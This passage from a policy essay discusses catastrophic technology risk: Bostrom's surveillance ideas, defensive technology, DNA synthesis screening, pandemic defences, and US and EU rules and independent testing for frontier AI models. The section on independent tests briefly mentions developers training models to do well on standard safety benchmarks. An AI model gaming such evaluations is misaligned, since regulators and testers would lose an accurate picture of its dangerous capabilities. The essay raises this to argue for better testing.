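Suppose 10,000 people are willing to use the recipe, and the number needed to cause devastation is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Halving the willing population to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, and the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent.

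This argument applies only to the devastation of civilisation. For smaller attacks that each kill thousands of people, halving the number of willing attackers roughly halves the expected deaths. Bostrom also thinks vetting could help while a new method is still difficult. If only specialists in one kind of laboratory could use it, closer checks on applicants for those jobs might delay an attack by several years.

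### Surveillance and its dangers

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with an imagined system, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record almost continuously. AI software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

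The loss of liberty could be much greater. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He also thinks the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after attackers had destroyed a few great cities. At that rate, catching 8,000 plotters would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

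Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could also help despots prevent rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew they were always being recorded might become afraid to say anything unusual. A global authority might be needed to make every state police its population, since one that refused could leave everyone exposed. But if people with a harmful ideology took control of a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible.

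It may be too late to start building such a system once somebody discovers a simple recipe. Bostrom thinks building it would take years, while there might be only hours or days of warning. He suggests states could develop the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that even this would make oppression more likely, since a later government could start using the system for its own purposes.

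Suppose universal surveillance lowered the chance of devastation by one percentage point and raised the chance of lasting tyranny by two. Surveillance would then be worth having only if devastation were more than twice as bad as tyranny. Nobody has reliable estimates of any of these quantities. Bostrom's argument gives a reason to favour stronger policing, but only as strong a reason as the case for the vulnerable world hypothesis. He does not say that this reason outweighs the risk of tyranny.

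Nielsen asks whether surveillance could protect people without oppressing them, an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Such surveillance would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most technology. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, backed by mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

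He is encouraged that large technology companies seem to do much less harm than East Germany's secret police did, even though Apple knows far more about him than the secret police knew about most citizens. He also points out that governments usually design surveillance with little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, so there may be fairly easy improvements that nobody has tried.

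Nielsen does not offer a design, and his comparison with Apple is limited because Apple, unlike a government, can't imprison anyone. Even if a mathematical proof showed that software deletes a recording after a day, a future parliament could repeal the law that requires the deletion. His proposal is still useful as a standard. If a government wants more surveillance to stop mass-casualty attacks, the public can ask what would keep officials from using it for anything else.

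### Building the defences first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is less drastic. It means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after. If a dangerous method would otherwise appear in 2040 and the defence in 2045, delaying the method by two years and finishing the defence three years early would remove the gap. This could work even if people eventually invent everything that can be invented. It would not solve the problem if destruction remained permanently easier than defence.

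Protective inventions often lack buyers because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. Suppose cleaner air in an office costs an employer $100 per worker each year, saves the employer $60 in sick leave, and prevents $200 worth of illness among other people. Society would gain $160, but the employer would lose $40 and so probably won't buy it. Protection against a rare catastrophe is even harder to sell, because a customer may pay for decades without seeing a benefit.

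Economists often recommend taxing activities that harm other people, and Nielsen suggests that an AI danger tax might work this way. The tax could also cover harm from open-weight models. But he notes that past harm and possible future harm pose different problems. A government can estimate the damage from present misuse, but it would have to guess the damage from a recipe nobody has found. Taxing a developer after a massacre would also be too late, and the developer might be unable to pay.

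Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out his version in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He emphasises building defences quickly more than holding other technologies back. He also prefers defences that do not give one authority power over everybody else. Clean air, for example, protects people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous.

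Nielsen finds a lot of overlap between Buterin's and Bostrom's ideas, but says that Buterin pays more attention to making protection profitable. Nielsen thinks neither has worked out how to do that, though he likes Buterin's efforts to find new ways of paying for public goods. Buterin's approach avoids much of the danger of tyranny, but it helps only where somebody can build a defence, and nobody knows how to protect a city cheaply from a nuclear explosion.

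### Checking DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These suppliers can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that contained a dangerous sequence. Voluntary screening was therefore failing badly at the time of the test, though the result doesn't show how many buyers could have caused harm, since they would still have needed considerable skill.

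The United States has since tightened its rules. The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced it with a policy under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets screening standards and verifies that screeners meet them. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

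The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, welcomes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* but wants Congress to extend it to the whole market. The rules also cover machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, a later president could revise it, and it does not bind people who receive no federal money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close that gap, and major American suppliers support a law that covers everyone.

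Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. This may be quicker than waiting for a treaty, but it gives suppliers who don't sell there little reason to change. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit. The goals are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognised the danger, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order, whereas only 5 per cent refused to fill one in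 the MIT test. Even imperfect screening may help, because a flagged order can also lead the police to an attacker.

### Can defenders keep up with a disease?

If an attacker does release a disease, detecting it early can leave a government with far fewer people to trace and treat. If infections double every three days, for example, they grow 128-fold in three weeks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring. But detection saves lives only if somebody acts on it, and officials may hesitate to close schools or airports over a handful of unexplained illnesses.

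Cleaner air could slow an airborne disease before anyone noticed it. Buildings can filter the air, bring in more from outside, or disinfect it with far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that researchers hope to use safely around people. If an outbreak starts with one person and each infected person infects 2.5 others, the tenth round of infection contains about 9,500 people. If cleaner air halved the number each person infects, that round would contain about nine. This example assumes the protection works everywhere people catch the disease, which it wouldn't in practice. Much of the evidence on far-UVC comes from laboratories and test rooms, and nobody has yet equipped a whole city with it.

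Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly eleven months later, by which time governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. An international effort now aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. The reported death toll from Covid-19 was still below 200,000 100 days after the genome was published. Making and distributing the doses would take more time.

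Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology because diseases spread on their own, while defenders have to organise detection, treatment and vaccination for huge numbers of people. Unless defenders respond extremely quickly, most of the harm will already have happened. He supports work on all these defences but expects only limited help from them. For now he would rely mainly on preventing attacks, including through safeguards on AI models.

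His argument is strongest against defences that people have to organise after an attack. Clean air and a store of good masks would already be in place, and nobody would have to identify the disease first. Defenders also have far more money and people than a small group working in secret. Covid-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so governments could spend a great deal on such protection and still save money if it prevented one similar pandemic. Nielsen mentions a 2020 essay by Carl Shulman that imagines a world immune to catastrophic biological threats, including cities hardened to the standard of the most secure laboratories.

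Amodei describes the present situation and accepts that future technology might shift the balance. The more hopeful view is mostly about what people could build, but a company that releases a model this year can't rely on air filters that haven't been installed.

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building layered defences now, before it is certain that AI can help make biological weapons. Several imperfect layers can be very effective together. If an attack had to get past three barriers, and each independently stopped 70 per cent of attacks, only about 3 per cent would get through. Real barriers, like the steps in an attack, are less independent than this.

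### Which defences work against an unforeseen danger?

DNA screening works best against sequences that scientists already know are dangerous. Customer checks depend less on a list of known threats, but a new method might not require the attacker to buy DNA at all. Air filters and masks can reduce the spread of an airborne disease that nobody has seen before, though they would do little about one that spreads in food or water. A monitoring system that looks for any unusual pattern of illness is more likely to catch a new disease than one that tests only for known ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats".

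A broad defence can work even when its builders misunderstand the danger. London's sewers are an encouraging example. In the 1860s the city built a huge new network, largely because officials believed that foul smells caused disease. They were wrong about how cholera spreads, but the sewers kept human waste out of drinking water, and London's last great cholera epidemic, in 1866, was in a district that the new system did not yet fully serve. The officials did, however, know that cholera existed and that the city was filthy.

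None of these biological defences would help much if the recipe were something like Bostrom's easy nukes. He considers several more general measures and finds gaps in all of them. His story about Szilard shows how secrecy and bans on materials could fail, and the threat of punishment won't deter an attacker who doesn't mind being caught.

Bostrom thinks surveillance comes closest to a general answer, but it also depends on knowing what to look for. On Nielsen's planet of burning sand, an officer monitoring the surveillance would have no reason to stop someone from making oxygen. Surveillance might catch someone who talked about wanting to kill everyone, but not a curious scientist whose experiment went wrong. It would be far more useful after the first attack, if enough of civilisation survived to use it.

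Resilience measures such as food reserves, backup power and spare hospital beds offer some protection against many kinds of disaster. They address Manheim's worry about systems that can't survive the loss of one part. They would not stop somebody from destroying a city, but they could stop the loss of one city from disrupting a whole country. They would not be enough against a recipe that could kill everyone in a single use, which would have to be kept from being discovered or used even once.

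### What the law requires before a release

American states have mostly asked AI companies to be open about risk. The Carnegie Endowment traces this focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that put more emphasis on liability than later state bills did. The governor vetoed it in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a wider consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

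California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law gives the state power to approve or block a release.

The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. A recipe that let hundreds of people each kill thirty might therefore fall outside the definition, even though thousands would die in total. The draft Great American AI Act, an earlier federal proposal, had no single-incident condition.

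The European Union's Code of Practice goes further for companies that sign it. Before releasing a model that might pose a risk on the largest scale, they must assess dangers including chemical and biological weapons, and report to the EU's AI Office. They also agree not to go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The act allows the European Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, though developers do not need the Commission's approval to release one.

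The United States has no comparable law, though members of Congress have proposed several. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter rules for larger developers. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The July version would also have overridden new state laws on some of the same subjects.

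Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three has passed, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

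| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California law, in force | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | No |
| RAISE Act | New York law, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Assess the risks and report to the AI Office | Not by itself, but the AI Act allows restrictions and recalls |
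| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent audits and risk assessments | Yes, if passed |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before release | Yes, if passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Yes, if passed |

The proposals differ in when and how the government would act. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need permission before releasing an advanced model. This requirement matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might struggle to predict which models the government would stop. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

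The plans are still unsettled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on a separate Senate draft wanted both a power to block releases and a rule overriding state AI laws. If none of the bills passes before the new Congress meets in January, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Even a strong American law could not stop a developer in another country from publishing a model's weights. Amodei generally doubts that countries will cooperate on AI, but he thinks biological weapons might be an exception, because even dictators do not want large bioterrorist attacks. In the United States, he would start with transparency and add stricter rules as the evidence of danger becomes clearer. He thinks it may soon be time for a law aimed specifically at biological risks.

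### Independent tests

The power to block models is useful only if officials can tell which ones to block. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the Commerce Department had to improvise when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, and that improvising would be more dangerous in biology. A program that attacks software can do harm immediately, so testers can measure its ability fairly directly. A biological attack also needs materials and laboratory work, so it is harder to tell when a model has become dangerous.

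SecureBio proposes that the federal government require independent biological tests for every model it buys or uses. Developers who submitted their models for testing and dealt with any problems the tests found would get some legal protection if those models later contributed to harm. SecureBio also wants standard tests that allow fair comparisons between models, and a national system that by default gives advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

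Standard tests would make it harder for a company to choose only tests that its model passes. But developers might train their models to do well on them, so testers would need to keep some questions secret and replace others. Legal protection could encourage a company to look for problems it would rather not find, but it could also give the company less reason to go beyond the official tests. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people. SecureBio makes such tests, so it would benefit from the demand for testing, though that doesn't make its proposals wrong.

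Virginia took a small step in this direction with a 2026 law that requires a state commission to study whether expert bodies could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that pass. Companies would take part voluntarily. SecureBio accepts that even good tests would not settle who should declare a model too dangerous or what should happen next.
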